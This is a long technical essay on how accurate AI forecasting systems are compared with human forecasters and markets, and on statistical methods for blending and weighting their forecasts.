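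In July, Good Judgment's evidence included Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led the bots in every season by a large margin. That statement went out of date less than six weeks later, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results. These results are useful evidence for the parity claim because the Pros and bots answered the same questions in the same week, and the Pros could discuss the questions.

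The institute acknowledged that its human forecasts were old and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, after talking with people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but he still linked to the July announcement. He was referring mainly to specialized systems and estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

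### Records earned by repeating a price

GPT-4.5 led the language models on market questions in fall 2025, ahead of several newer models, but its high rank mainly reflected the markets' accuracy. Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, half were within 0.5 percentage points of them, and 26 of 122 were identical.

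In August 2026, Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to test how common this problem was. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

Dominus describes this as the price the entries were shown, but that price was ten days older than the one used in scoring. The scores subtract the Brier score of the price on the day forecasts were due. On questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were given. On the public leaderboard, 239 of the 273 entries did no better than the newer price, and 204 did no better than an estimate of the older price's score. Systems that search the web could have found the newer price, so it is a fair standard for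 them.

Before the correction, two entries significantly beat the newer price, Cassi's by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). To remain significant after the correction, the best of 527 results generally needs a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still meaningful for these two entries because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

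That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard in 2024, than for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi for having the top score on largely the same data, so the p-value of 0.004 partly reflects that selection. The superforecasters also had the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Their result is therefore evidence that people can improve on a price they have seen, which is what a user who already has the price needs to know.

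A model's raw score can't answer that question. If the market price is m, the model's forecast is m + d and the outcome is y, then the model's Brier score minus the market's is

(m + d − y)² − (m − y)² = d² − 2d(y − m)

Here d is the model's adjustment to the price. If d is always zero, the model gets the market's excellent score but contributes nothing. Suppose the price is 40% and the model says 45%. The model's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.0575 if the event happens and worse by 0.0425 if it doesn't. Only score differences like these, over many questions, show whether the model's adjustments improve on the price.

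Even after subtracting the market's score, a model's score doesn't fully measure what the model would add to a combined forecast. Suppose the market's errors have a variance of 0.020. One model repeats the market price, so its error variance is also 0.020. Another forecasts without seeing the price and has a higher error variance of 0.030, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the market's. The copier ranks higher, yet combining it with the market leaves the error variance at 0.020 whatever the weights. Giving the independent model 36% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.0155. Weights based on the leaderboard would favor the copier, so experiments that blend models with market prices are more informative.

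The record of a model that copies market prices also can't show how well it would forecast a question with no market. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models did only slightly better than a constant 50% forecast. Other entries may depend on the price just as much. For several anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard, 41% to 67% of their forecasts were within half a point of a market price. This doesn't prove that they copied, because a good forecaster often agrees with a good market, especially when the price is near 0% or 100%.

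Running the same system with and without market prices would show how much its accuracy depends on them. ForecastBench has done this only for its own baseline models, so nobody outside Cassi knows how accurate its system is without the prices. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard for baseline models, where models forecast without market prices.

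## Experiments that combine human and model forecasts

Some researchers have measured how much a model adds to a human or market forecast by combining the two and scoring the result. In several experiments, adding a model's forecast improved the crowd or market forecast even though the model was less accurate on its own. In others, combining the two did not help. The difference depended mostly on how much less accurate the model was and how far its forecast was from the human or market forecast.

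### Early experiments

The largest early test used statistical models rather than language models. In the late 2010s, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined people with machines. One system, SAGE, showed volunteers machine forecasts while they worked, then pooled the human and machine forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and it corrected for overconfidence. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* that about 1,100 people forecast about 400 questions over eight months. The hybrid system was more accurate than a group of people who had no machine forecasts.

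In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues compared the combined forecast of 12 language models with that of 925 people in a three-month tournament. Across 31 yes/no questions, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. In a second study, showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the people's median forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and model forecasts was even more accurate.

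When a model revises its forecast after seeing another one, the size of the revision also implies a weight. A move from 40% to 50% when the human median is 70% gives that median a third of the weight. The weights implied by GPT-4's and Claude 2's revisions apparently worked less well than equal weights. However, the sample was small, and the people were not elite forecasters. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, described them to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, as "educated, reasonably numerate adults".

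In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news before forecasting. It had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions from several forecasting platforms, where the crowds scored 0.149. A linear pool that gave the system 20% of the weight and the crowd 80% scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

### Two tests against market prices

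Alur and colleagues fitted weights for combining their AIA Forecaster's forecasts with prediction market prices. They collected 322 markets that resolved in April and May 2025, leaving out sports, weather and thinly traded markets. The system made forecasts for five dates in the life of each market, or 1,610 in all. It had a Brier score of 0.126, and the market price had 0.111. The best-fitting weights were 33% on the system and 67% on the market. The blend scored 0.106 on forecasts left out of the fitting, so adding the system's forecasts improved on the market price even though the price was more accurate than the system alone.

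The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight is 12% to 47%, but the researchers give no interval for the gain of 0.005. Five forecasts about one market share the same outcome, so they provide less evidence than forecasts on five separate questions. The gain is roughly four standard errors if all 1,610 forecasts count as independent, but slightly less than two if each market counts once.

Leaked answers could also explain some of the gain. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. The share of affected forecasts could be higher, since the system reads many results for each one. Knowing the answer for about 8% of the forecasts could alone have produced the whole gain. A check on ForecastBench suggests a much smaller effect, since removing every flagged response raised the Brier score by only 0.0002.

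In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) kept answers from leaking through search by saving search results while the questions were still open. In September 2026 they chose 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all with prices between 10% and 90%. They saved results from four search services every two days. Once 144 questions had resolved, they gave the saved results, with market prices removed, to four models released before the questions opened.

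On the last date before each event, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.219, and the market had 0.176. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189. A blend that gave the models 20% of the weight, as Halawi and colleagues had, scored 0.179. Neither blend beat the market, but the second fell short by only 0.003, about one standard error, so a small weight on the models might still help on other questions.

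### Why the results differ

The rule that the error of an average equals the average error minus the spread also applies to a blend of a model and a market. If the model gets weight w, then

blend's Brier score = w × (model's score) + (1 − w) × (market's score) − w(1 − w) × D

Here D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. It is 0.04 if they typically differ by 20 percentage points. If G is the amount by which the model's Brier score is worse than the market's, the best weight on the model is

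w = ½ − G/(2D)

and the blend then beats the market by w²D. A less accurate model therefore deserves some weight whenever G is smaller than D. This is the optimal-weight formula from the theory of combining forecasts, rewritten to use Brier scores in place of the correlation between errors. For two forecasters of given accuracy, less correlated errors mean a larger D.

The scores of the model, the market and one blend are enough to calculate D. The table gives the result for three of the experiments.

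| Experiment | Model's Brier score | Crowd's or market's | G | D | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 23% |
| Alur and colleagues, 322 markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.043 | 33% |
| Tao and colleagues, all dates | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.025 | 0.026 | about 0 |
| Tao and colleagues, last date | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.035 | below 0 |

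The ForecastGym models' forecasts differed from the market's almost as much as the AIA Forecaster's did on the last date, but their accuracy trailed the market's by much more. If the AIA Forecaster had trailed its market by 0.043 and its forecasts had differed from the market's just as much as they did, its best weight would also have been about zero. The difference in accuracy is therefore enough to explain why one blend worked and the other didn't.

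One likely reason for that difference is how the models got their information. The AIA Forecaster runs its own searches and follows up on what it finds, while the ForecastGym models had to rely on results from another model's queries. Tao and colleagues examined the cases where the models trailed the market most, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, the highest projection of first-week sales in the search results was 46,000 units. Market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

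The AIA Forecaster came closer to the market in a small live test, which ruled out leaked answers. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, it scored 0.100 without access to market prices, compared with 0.111 for the market. The difference was not statistically significant, but the formula gives a model half the weight when G is zero, so a model that only matches the market can still receive a large share of the blend.

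### When a person makes the model worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found no benefit from adding the best person's judgment to the best model's. People and models ranked 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they expected each to raise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. The best of three investors with MBA training reached 0.45, and combining the two rankings gave 0.67.

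Equal weighting was a poor choice for forecasters with such different skill, but their similarity also mattered. If two sets of rankings have the same spread, the correlation between their average and the outcome is

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between the two rankings. A result of 0.67 implies that r was about 0.58. With that much overlap, the investor's best weight would have been only about 4%, and the combination would still have scored 0.74. If r had been 0.2, even equal weights would have produced 0.77, better than the model alone.

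People had little chance to contribute anything different because everyone read the same 500-word summaries, which left out each venture's name and how much it had raised. An investor who could call the founders or try the product might have deserved more weight. The sample of 30 ventures was also small, and the researchers identified the best investor only after seeing the results.

The choice of accuracy measure matters here too. A crowd of 346 managers produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, but its top five ventures raised 85% as much money as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Someone looking for a few big successes might weight the crowd above the investor. But a single venture accounted for about two-fifths of the true top five's total, so this result could depend on one lucky pick.

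### Better models may disagree less with people

As models improve, G shrinks, so they should get more weight. Their forecasts may also differ less from people's, because more accurate models tend to agree more with human crowds (Jeddi and others, 2026, cited by Peng and colleagues). A more accurate model could then improve the human forecast less than a weaker one would. The table shows three hypothetical models.

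| Model | G | D | Best weight on the model | Improvement on the human forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, often disagrees with people | 0.020 | 0.050 | 30% | 0.0045 |
| More accurate, mostly agrees | 0.005 | 0.012 | 29% | 0.0010 |
| More accurate, often disagrees | 0.005 | 0.050 | 45% | 0.0101 |

The second model is much more accurate than the first and gets nearly the same weight, yet it improves the human forecast by less than a quarter as much. It might be most useful for replacing the people where their time is expensive. The third model is both more accurate and more useful in a blend. The finding by Jeddi and others suggests that models move toward the second row as they improve, but a user has to measure D as well as accuracy to find out where a particular model falls.

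The same arithmetic applies if a model becomes more accurate than the human crowd. The crowd's best weight in the combined forecast is still above zero as long as its disagreement with the model is large enough compared with its shortfall in accuracy.

### Which questions a model improves

Using a single weight assumes the model is equally useful on every question. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether past results can show where it helps more. They used 4,974 resolved yes/no questions, each with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a set of statistical models. Four open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, forecast the same questions without search or access to the outside forecast.

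Tiwari and colleagues judge a model's value as a replacement for an outside forecast by whether it is more accurate, and its value in a combination by whether its disagreements with that forecast tend to point toward the outcome. For example, suppose a market puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and a model says 55%. If the model has usually been 15 points below the market on such questions, and the events have happened 3 points less often than the market implied, the best weight on the model is 3/15, or 20%, which gives a blended forecast of 67%.

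Their method, which they call a competence gate, works through the questions in date order and uses only the answers known at each point. For each of nine sources of questions, it estimates weights for the outside forecast and the four models. The weights must add up to 1, but they can be negative. The method then pulls each source's weights toward those for the whole data set, and pulls less as more of that source's questions resolve. Finally, it recalibrates the blend using the blend's past forecasts.

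| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Blend with the same weights for all sources | 0.0743 |
| Blend with separate weights for each source | 0.0732 |
| Best method that also used features of each question | 0.0730 |

The best model's error was 25% higher than the outside forecast's, yet the blend with separate weights had an error 3.4% lower than the outside forecast's (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). About two-fifths of that gain came from letting the weights differ between sources. Allowing negative weights also helped, as the gain fell to 2.5% when all weights had to be zero or higher.

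Tiwari and colleagues also tried four flexible methods that could adapt to individual questions by taking into account how much the models disagreed, how far the outside forecast was from 50% and how long the question had left to run. None was significantly more accurate than the simpler method with one set of weights per source.

The sources themselves differed a great deal, as these six of the nine show.

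| Source | Questions | Outside forecast's Brier score | Blend's Brier score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
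| Share prices and other financial data | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

The models added little to the forecasts from Polymarket, where people trade with real money, and much more to those from Manifold, which uses play money. The improvements on Polymarket and on the financial data were not statistically significant.

Within each source, the models helped more on questions that had attracted fewer people. Their combined weight averaged 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 3% in the quarter with the most. In a separate test on later questions, adding the models improved the Brier score by 0.0020 in the quarter with the least participation and by 0.0001 in the quarter with the most. Questions that attract more people may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra participants make a model redundant. But users can see the number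 of participants in advance, so it is a convenient guide to how much weight to give the models.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would beat the outside forecast on a given question. Predictions based on past results had an AUC of 0.681, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' stated confidence was no help, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.50. The predictions based on past results also took the source into account, so differences between sources may explain some of their success. Still, blending produced an average improvement of 0.0050 on the questions they ranked highly, across all possible cutoffs, compared with 0.0025 on questions chosen at random.

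A later test was less conclusive. On 1,173 questions from February 26, 2026 onward, the blend improved the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the earlier 0.0025, but the confidence interval includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800 separate events to confirm an effect of that size, and they had 947. They also generated the models' forecasts after the fact. The models' training cutoffs were at least 31 days before the forecast dates, but contamination remains possible and would make the models look more useful than they are.

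These were also fairly small models that couldn't look up news. A current bot with a search tool has more information about each question, but much of what it finds is already reflected in the market price. The results are therefore better evidence for varying a model's weight by source and participation than for any particular weight.

ForecastGym suggests that a model's weight could also depend on the question's subject and on whether the available evidence agrees. On standard sports bets, such as who would win a match, the models' Brier scores were within 0.004 of the market's, so almost all of their shortfall came from other subjects. GPT-5.6 Terra trailed the market by about 0.018 when the saved search results pointed one way, compared with 0.044 when they were mixed. However, the language model that labeled the evidence knew the outcomes, so this second finding needs another test with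 a judge that doesn't.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) examined how people and language models responded to headlines that tend to bring out ethnic and gender bias. A plain average of several models could make the bias worse, because the models were too similar. Weights that depended on the headline reduced bias and improved accuracy, and adding people to the pool strengthened both effects. The study didn't involve forecasting, so it supports hybrid crowds in general but doesn't show which weights a forecaster should use.

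### Whether the model should see the human forecast first

Showing a model the outside forecast tends to improve the model's score, but it can make the model less useful in a blend. When Tiwari and colleagues added the outside forecast to the prompt, the models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the most a blend could gain from them fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007.

Moving toward the outside forecast doesn't necessarily lose information. If a model always went halfway, a user could undo the change by doubling its weight, since 40% on the halfway forecast gives the same blend as 20% on the original. In this experiment, the average disagreement shrank by 43%. If the models had moved by that proportion on every question, their best weight would have risen by about three-quarters. Instead, it fell from 13% to 6%. The shift probably removed many of the useful disagreements.

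This also affects how to read one of the AIA Forecaster's results. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. A blend with fitted weights of 87% on the system and 14% on the market (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding) scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing to the system's forecasts. But 0.075 is also the score they report for a version of the system with the price in its prompt, while the version without the price scored 0.085. If the blend used the version with the price, the system's forecasts had already benefited from the market, and a user who ignored the market would lose that benefit.

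*Beyond Brier* measures how much a model's forecast improves a statistical prediction that already includes the market price. The improvement was essentially zero for language models on ForecastBench, many of which received the price and gave forecasts close to it.

A model can still make reasonable use of a market price. When Tao and colleagues showed the market's quotes to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap between its forecasts and the quotes shrank by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but remained 0.010 worse than the market's. An equal blend of the market and the four models' average scored 0.006 worse than the market. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the blend used four models instead of one, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that averaging works better than asking a model to revise its forecast.

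The same choice arises when people consult a model. In the randomized experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, people with a capable assistant were about a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts. If people record their forecasts before seeing the model's, the separate forecasts can still be used in a weighted average, and people can revise theirs afterward.

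### Pooling Pro forecasters and bots

Metaculus's Pros and its best bots are good candidates for a combined forecast because they are now close in accuracy and work separately. The results described earlier compare the two teams and don't include a score for a joint forecast, but they are enough to estimate roughly how accurate a plain average would be.

If the bots' head-to-head score against the Pros on a question is 100 × d, an equally weighted linear pool beats the average of the two teams' log scores by at most 100 × d²/8 points. In spring 2026 the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so pooling would have added at most about 0.4 points on average. The bots were 1.25 points behind the Pros, so the average of the two teams was about 0.6 points behind. The pool would have finished at least 0.2 points behind the Pros, which is practically the same score.

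By summer the gap was only 0.26 points. If the two teams disagreed as much as they had in the spring, the pool could have been up to 0.3 points ahead of the Pros. But on 99 questions, the margin of error for that difference would be about 1.8 points, and confirming a 0.3-point lead would take more than 3,000 questions.

Extremizing the pool might increase the gain. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, no amount of extremizing would probably have made an equal blend as accurate as the Pros alone. The bots were then 20 points behind the Pros, and a plain average of the two would have scored at least 7 points worse than the Pros alone.

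## Weighting methods for short records and new model versions

Developers replace their models long before thousands of questions resolve, so users have to choose weights while records are short. A new model version starts with no record. Users can still choose sensible weights if they treat only part of a forecaster's measured lead as real and use the previous version's record as a starting point for the new one.

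### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the user subtracts one's Brier score from the other's on each question. If these differences have a true average of g and a standard deviation of s, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about

n = 7.85 × (s/g)²

independent questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of success.

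| Standard deviation per question | Average gap of 0.02 | Average gap of 0.01 | Average gap of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 196 | 785 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.20 | 785 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 785 questions, or more than two and a half seasons of Metaculus's spring tournament. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many questions.

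A user can estimate s before any question resolves. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that luck in the outcomes contributes a standard deviation no larger than the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. For forecasters who typically differ by 10 points, this is at most 0.1. Over 100 questions, their average scores would then have to differ by more than 0.02 before equal skill looked implausible, whereas the paper's author won a prediction tournament by 0.002.

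Comparing two forecasters' scores question by question removes most of the luck, because both face the same outcomes. In Lu's data, the expert forecasters' average Brier score on 157 questions had a standard error of 0.019, which implies a standard deviation of 0.24 per question. If two forecasters whose scores varied that much answered separate sets of questions, detecting a gap of 0.01 between their average scores would take about 8,800 questions each.

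Improvements on a market price are often smaller than 0.01. The simulations in *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, produced leads of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market. Detecting leads of this size with the same 80% chance would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, so ranking leading models this finely would take several years.

These numbers apply to independent questions. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, each group counts as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent questions. This is the formula for the effective number of forecasters, applied to questions. For example, 300 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 100 independent questions. Score differences on five questions about the same election can easily be this correlated.

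### Believing part of a measured lead

Statistical significance is too strict a standard for setting weights. A user who waits for 785 questions to reach it still has to combine forecasts in the meantime, and weighting them equally also means guessing that the forecasters are equally good. Shrinkage gives the best estimate at any length of record.

The measured gap between two forecasters has a variance of s²/n because of luck. Before seeing any scores, the user also has an expectation about the true gap, with a variance of t². Weighting the measurement and the expectation by the inverse of their variances gives

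estimated gap = expected gap + n/(n + k) × (measured gap − expected gap), where k = s²/t²

If s is 0.1 and t is 0.01, k is 100. Suppose the user expects no gap and measures a lead of 0.02. After 50 questions, the user should estimate the true lead at a third of that, or about 0.007. The fraction rises to three quarters after 300 questions and 89% after 785.

The formula requires an estimate of t, the standard deviation of true skill. A user who has scores for many similar forecasters can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the forecasters' average scores. Suppose the averages after 100 questions have a standard deviation of 0.014. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so the variance of true skill is about 0.0002 − 0.0001 = 0.0001, and t is about 0.01.

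Season-to-season correlations also give an estimate of k. If skill is stable, the correlation between two seasons of n questions each should be about n/(n + k). Ordinary forecasters' rankings in the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of 0.38 between seasons of roughly 100 questions, so k was about 160.

The same reasoning supports equal weights among Metaculus's ten leading bots of spring 2026. Luck alone would typically spread the average scores of ten equally good bots over 6.8 points, and the actual range was 5.7. Choosing the ten highest scorers compresses the range somewhat, so the bots may still differ slightly in skill, but the scores give no basis for estimating those differences.

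When records are short, it is better to shrink bots toward the average of similar bots and Pros toward the average of Pros. Shrinking both toward the average of all entrants would make a weak bot and a Pro look more alike than they probably are.

Tiwari and colleagues tested shrinkage on weights for language models. Their method pulls the weights for each question source toward those for all sources, keeping a fraction n/(n + 50) of the source's own estimate, where n is the number of outcomes from that source. By the end of their data, Wikipedia questions had 61 outcomes, so their own estimate counted for 55%, while Polymarket's counted for 97%. The method gave the models no weight and used the outside forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved across all sources.

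Shrinkage improved the Brier score by about 0.0002 in that test, less than the 0.0007 from recalibrating the blend afterward. The alternative settings included values of k from 10 to 200 in place of 50, and the best of them improved the final score by only 0.0001, so a user doesn't need a precise value of k. However, most of the questions came from sources with hundreds of outcomes, where shrinkage has little effect. It should matter more for a bot with only 50 outcomes.

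### Starting a new version from the old one's record

When a developer replaces a model, the old version's record is still informative, but the new version may not forecast equally well. One compromise is to estimate the new version's gap by adding the usual improvement between versions to the old version's estimated gap. The variance of this estimate is the remaining variance of the old version's estimate plus the variance of the changes between versions.

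Suppose the uncertainty about the old version and the variation in the effects of past upgrades each have a standard deviation of 0.005. The expectation for the new version then has a standard deviation of √(0.005² + 0.005²) = 0.0071. With s = 0.1, k is 200, so the new version's own record counts as much as the expectation only after 200 questions.

The variance should be larger if the developer also changed the prompt, the search tool or the way the bot combines several runs. After a complete rebuild, the old record may be less informative than the average of similar bots, so the user should start from that average. Users can measure how much the effects of upgrades vary by comparing past pairs of versions and subtracting the variation due to luck, as before. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had close and inconsistent results in Metaculus's spring tournament, which suggests that some upgrades change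 very little.

### An example from records to final weights

This example involves a human team, an old model and its successor. The numbers are invented, except for the expected improvement, which is based on Bastani and colleagues' estimate that the best models' Brier scores were improving by 0.016 a year.

1. **The old model's record.** The user expects models of this kind to match the team, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On 300 shared questions, the old model's Brier score was 0.008 worse than the team's. With k = 100, the user believes three quarters of this, so the estimate is 0.006 worse. The remaining uncertainty is 0.01 × √(100/400) = 0.005.
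2. **The expectation for the successor.** The new version comes out three months later, so the user expects an improvement of 0.004. That makes it 0.002 worse than the team, with an uncertainty of 0.0071.
3. **The successor's own record.** On its first 50 questions, the new version is 0.013 better than the team. This differs from the expectation by 0.015. With k = 200, the user believes a fifth of the difference, or 0.003, and estimates that the new version is 0.001 better than the team.
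4. **The disagreement between forecasters.** The team typically differs from each model by 13 points, and the two models differ from each other by 8 points. The average squared differences are therefore 0.0169 and 0.0064. The user can measure these without waiting for outcomes.
5. **The weights.** The best weight for the new model in a blend with the team is ½ + 0.001/(2 × 0.0169), or 53%. Including the old model with a positive weight would make the blend worse, since the old model is less accurate than its successor and often agrees with it.

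The table shows how the weights develop. The last row uses the measured gaps without shrinkage.

| Situation | Team | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the successor's release | 68% | 32% | – |
| Successor released, no scores yet | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| After 50 questions | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| After 50 questions, without shrinkage | 12% | 0% | 88% |

If the team's forecast on the next question is 30% and the new model's is 60%, the aggregate is 46% with shrinkage of the weights and 57% without it.

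The 88% weight would rest on a lead of 0.013 with a standard error of 0.014. If the new model is really 0.001 better than the team, giving it 53% of the weight improves on the team's Brier score by 0.0047, while giving it 88% improves on it by 0.0026. Equal weights would also gain 0.0047, so the main benefit of shrinkage here is preventing an extreme weight.

The remaining uncertainty about the new model is 0.0063, so its best weight could easily be 20 points above or below 53%. The weight needs no further adjustment for this uncertainty, because the blend's Brier score changes linearly with the gap between the forecasters. The weight with the best expected score therefore depends only on the average estimate of that gap.

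The old model gets no weight, but it still affects the result because it informs the expectation for its successor. It would get about 8% of the weight if the two models disagreed with each other as much as they disagree with the team.

### Updating weights after every question

The example requires guesses about how much skill varies and how much upgrades change it. Online methods don't need those guesses. They update the weights after each outcome and guarantee that the aggregate's total loss stays close to the best forecaster's, whatever the outcomes are.

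The simplest is exponential weights, which Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, describe as follows:

1. Give each forecaster a starting weight, such as 1/50 for each of 50 forecasters.
2. Use the weighted average of their probabilities as the aggregate.
3. When the question resolves, multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is the forecaster's squared error and η sets the speed of learning.
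4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

In the Anthropic supply chain example, the language model's forecast of 60% was the closest to the outcome. If the forecasters start with equal weights, this one question raises the model's weight from 33% to 36% with η = ½, or to 46% with η = 2.

With η = ½ and squared error between 0 and 1, the plain weighted average's total loss exceeds that of the best of K forecasters by at most 2 ln K. For 50 forecasters, this bound is 7.8, or 0.026 per question over 300 questions.

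Vovk's aggregating algorithm learns faster and has a better guarantee, because it replaces the weighted average with a slightly different formula. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, work it out for Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. On the modern scale, its steps for a yes/no question are:

1. Calculate A, the weighted average of e^(−2 × squared error) across the forecasters if the answer turns out to be Yes.
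2. Calculate B, the same average if the answer turns out to be No.
3. Forecast ½ + (ln A − ln B)/4, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
4. After the outcome, update the weights as before with η = 2.

For the three forecasts in the example, this gives 43.6%, compared with a plain average of 43.3%. The difference is larger when confident forecasters disagree. On Brier's original scale, the extra loss is at most ln K, and Vovk and Zhdanov prove that no method can guarantee a smaller constant. On the modern scale, the limit is half that.

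Both results depend on the shape of the squared-error loss. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) also reviews a more general guarantee, that the extra loss over T questions grows no faster than √(T ln K). For losses between 0 and 1, the usual bound is √(T ln K/2).

| Guarantee for 50 forecasters and 300 questions | Maximum extra loss in total | Per question |
|---|---|---|
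| General bound | 24.2 | 0.081 |
| Weighted average under squared error | 7.8 | 0.026 |
| Vovk's aggregating algorithm | 2.0 | 0.0065 |

An extra 0.081 per question is roughly the difference between a good Brier score of 0.17 and the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, so the general guarantee is useless for a record this short. Vovk's limit of about 0.007 is small enough to be useful, though close in size to the gaps between leading forecasters' scores.

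Vovk and Zhdanov tested the algorithm on four bookmakers' odds for 10,087 tennis matches. On the modern scale, its total loss was at most 0.60 above that of the best bookmaker up to that point, close to the guaranteed maximum of 0.69. The plain average of the four was at one point 1.90 behind, but that is only about 0.0002 when averaged over all the matches. The bookmakers were probably too similar for weighting to help much.

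These guarantees compare the aggregate with the best single forecaster rather than the best blend. Exponential weights eventually concentrate on one forecaster, even when giving weight to a second would improve the aggregate. Suppose one forecaster's average score is 0.01 better than another's and their forecasts typically differ by 13 percentage points. The best blend puts 80% of the weight on the better forecaster, however long the record. With η = ½, exponential weights would typically put 82% on that forecaster after 300 questions and 99% after 1,000. A user who wants a blend could add several fixed blends to the forecasters that the algorithm weights.

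### When the best forecaster changes or a new one joins

Exponential weights adjust slowly when a weak forecaster improves. If a forecaster scores 0.02 worse per question than the leader for 500 questions, then gets an upgrade and scores 0.02 better, its weight would take another 500 questions to catch up with the leader's.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, deal with this by comparing the aggregate with the best sequence of forecasters, one for each stretch of time. The extra loss grows with the number of changes of leader, but only logarithmically with the number of forecasters. Their fixed-share method adds one step to each update, which *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) writes as

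new weight = α/K + (1 − α) × updated weight

With α = 1% and 50 forecasters, each weight stays at or above 0.02%. Forecasters who fall behind also keep receiving a little weight from the leaders. With η = 2, the improved forecaster in the example would catch up in a little over 100 questions instead of 500. The drawbacks are that poor forecasters always keep a small weight and that the user has to choose α, which should be larger in a field where upgrades are frequent.

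Forecasters also skip questions. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) calls those who skip a question "asleep" and leaves their weights unchanged. The method combines only the forecasters who answered, updates their weights and rescales them so their total stays the same. If the language model skips a question, the aggregate combines the team's and the market's forecasts in proportion to their weights, and those two can gain or lose weight only relative to each other. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies this approach to temperature forecasts.

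Mourtada and Maillard describe an equivalent rule, which assigns the aggregate's own forecast to any absent forecaster, so that skipping a question neither helps nor hurts. A newcomer therefore starts as if it had agreed with the aggregate on every earlier question. This is a reasonable neutral assumption, and it prevents a bot from gaining weight by answering only easy questions.

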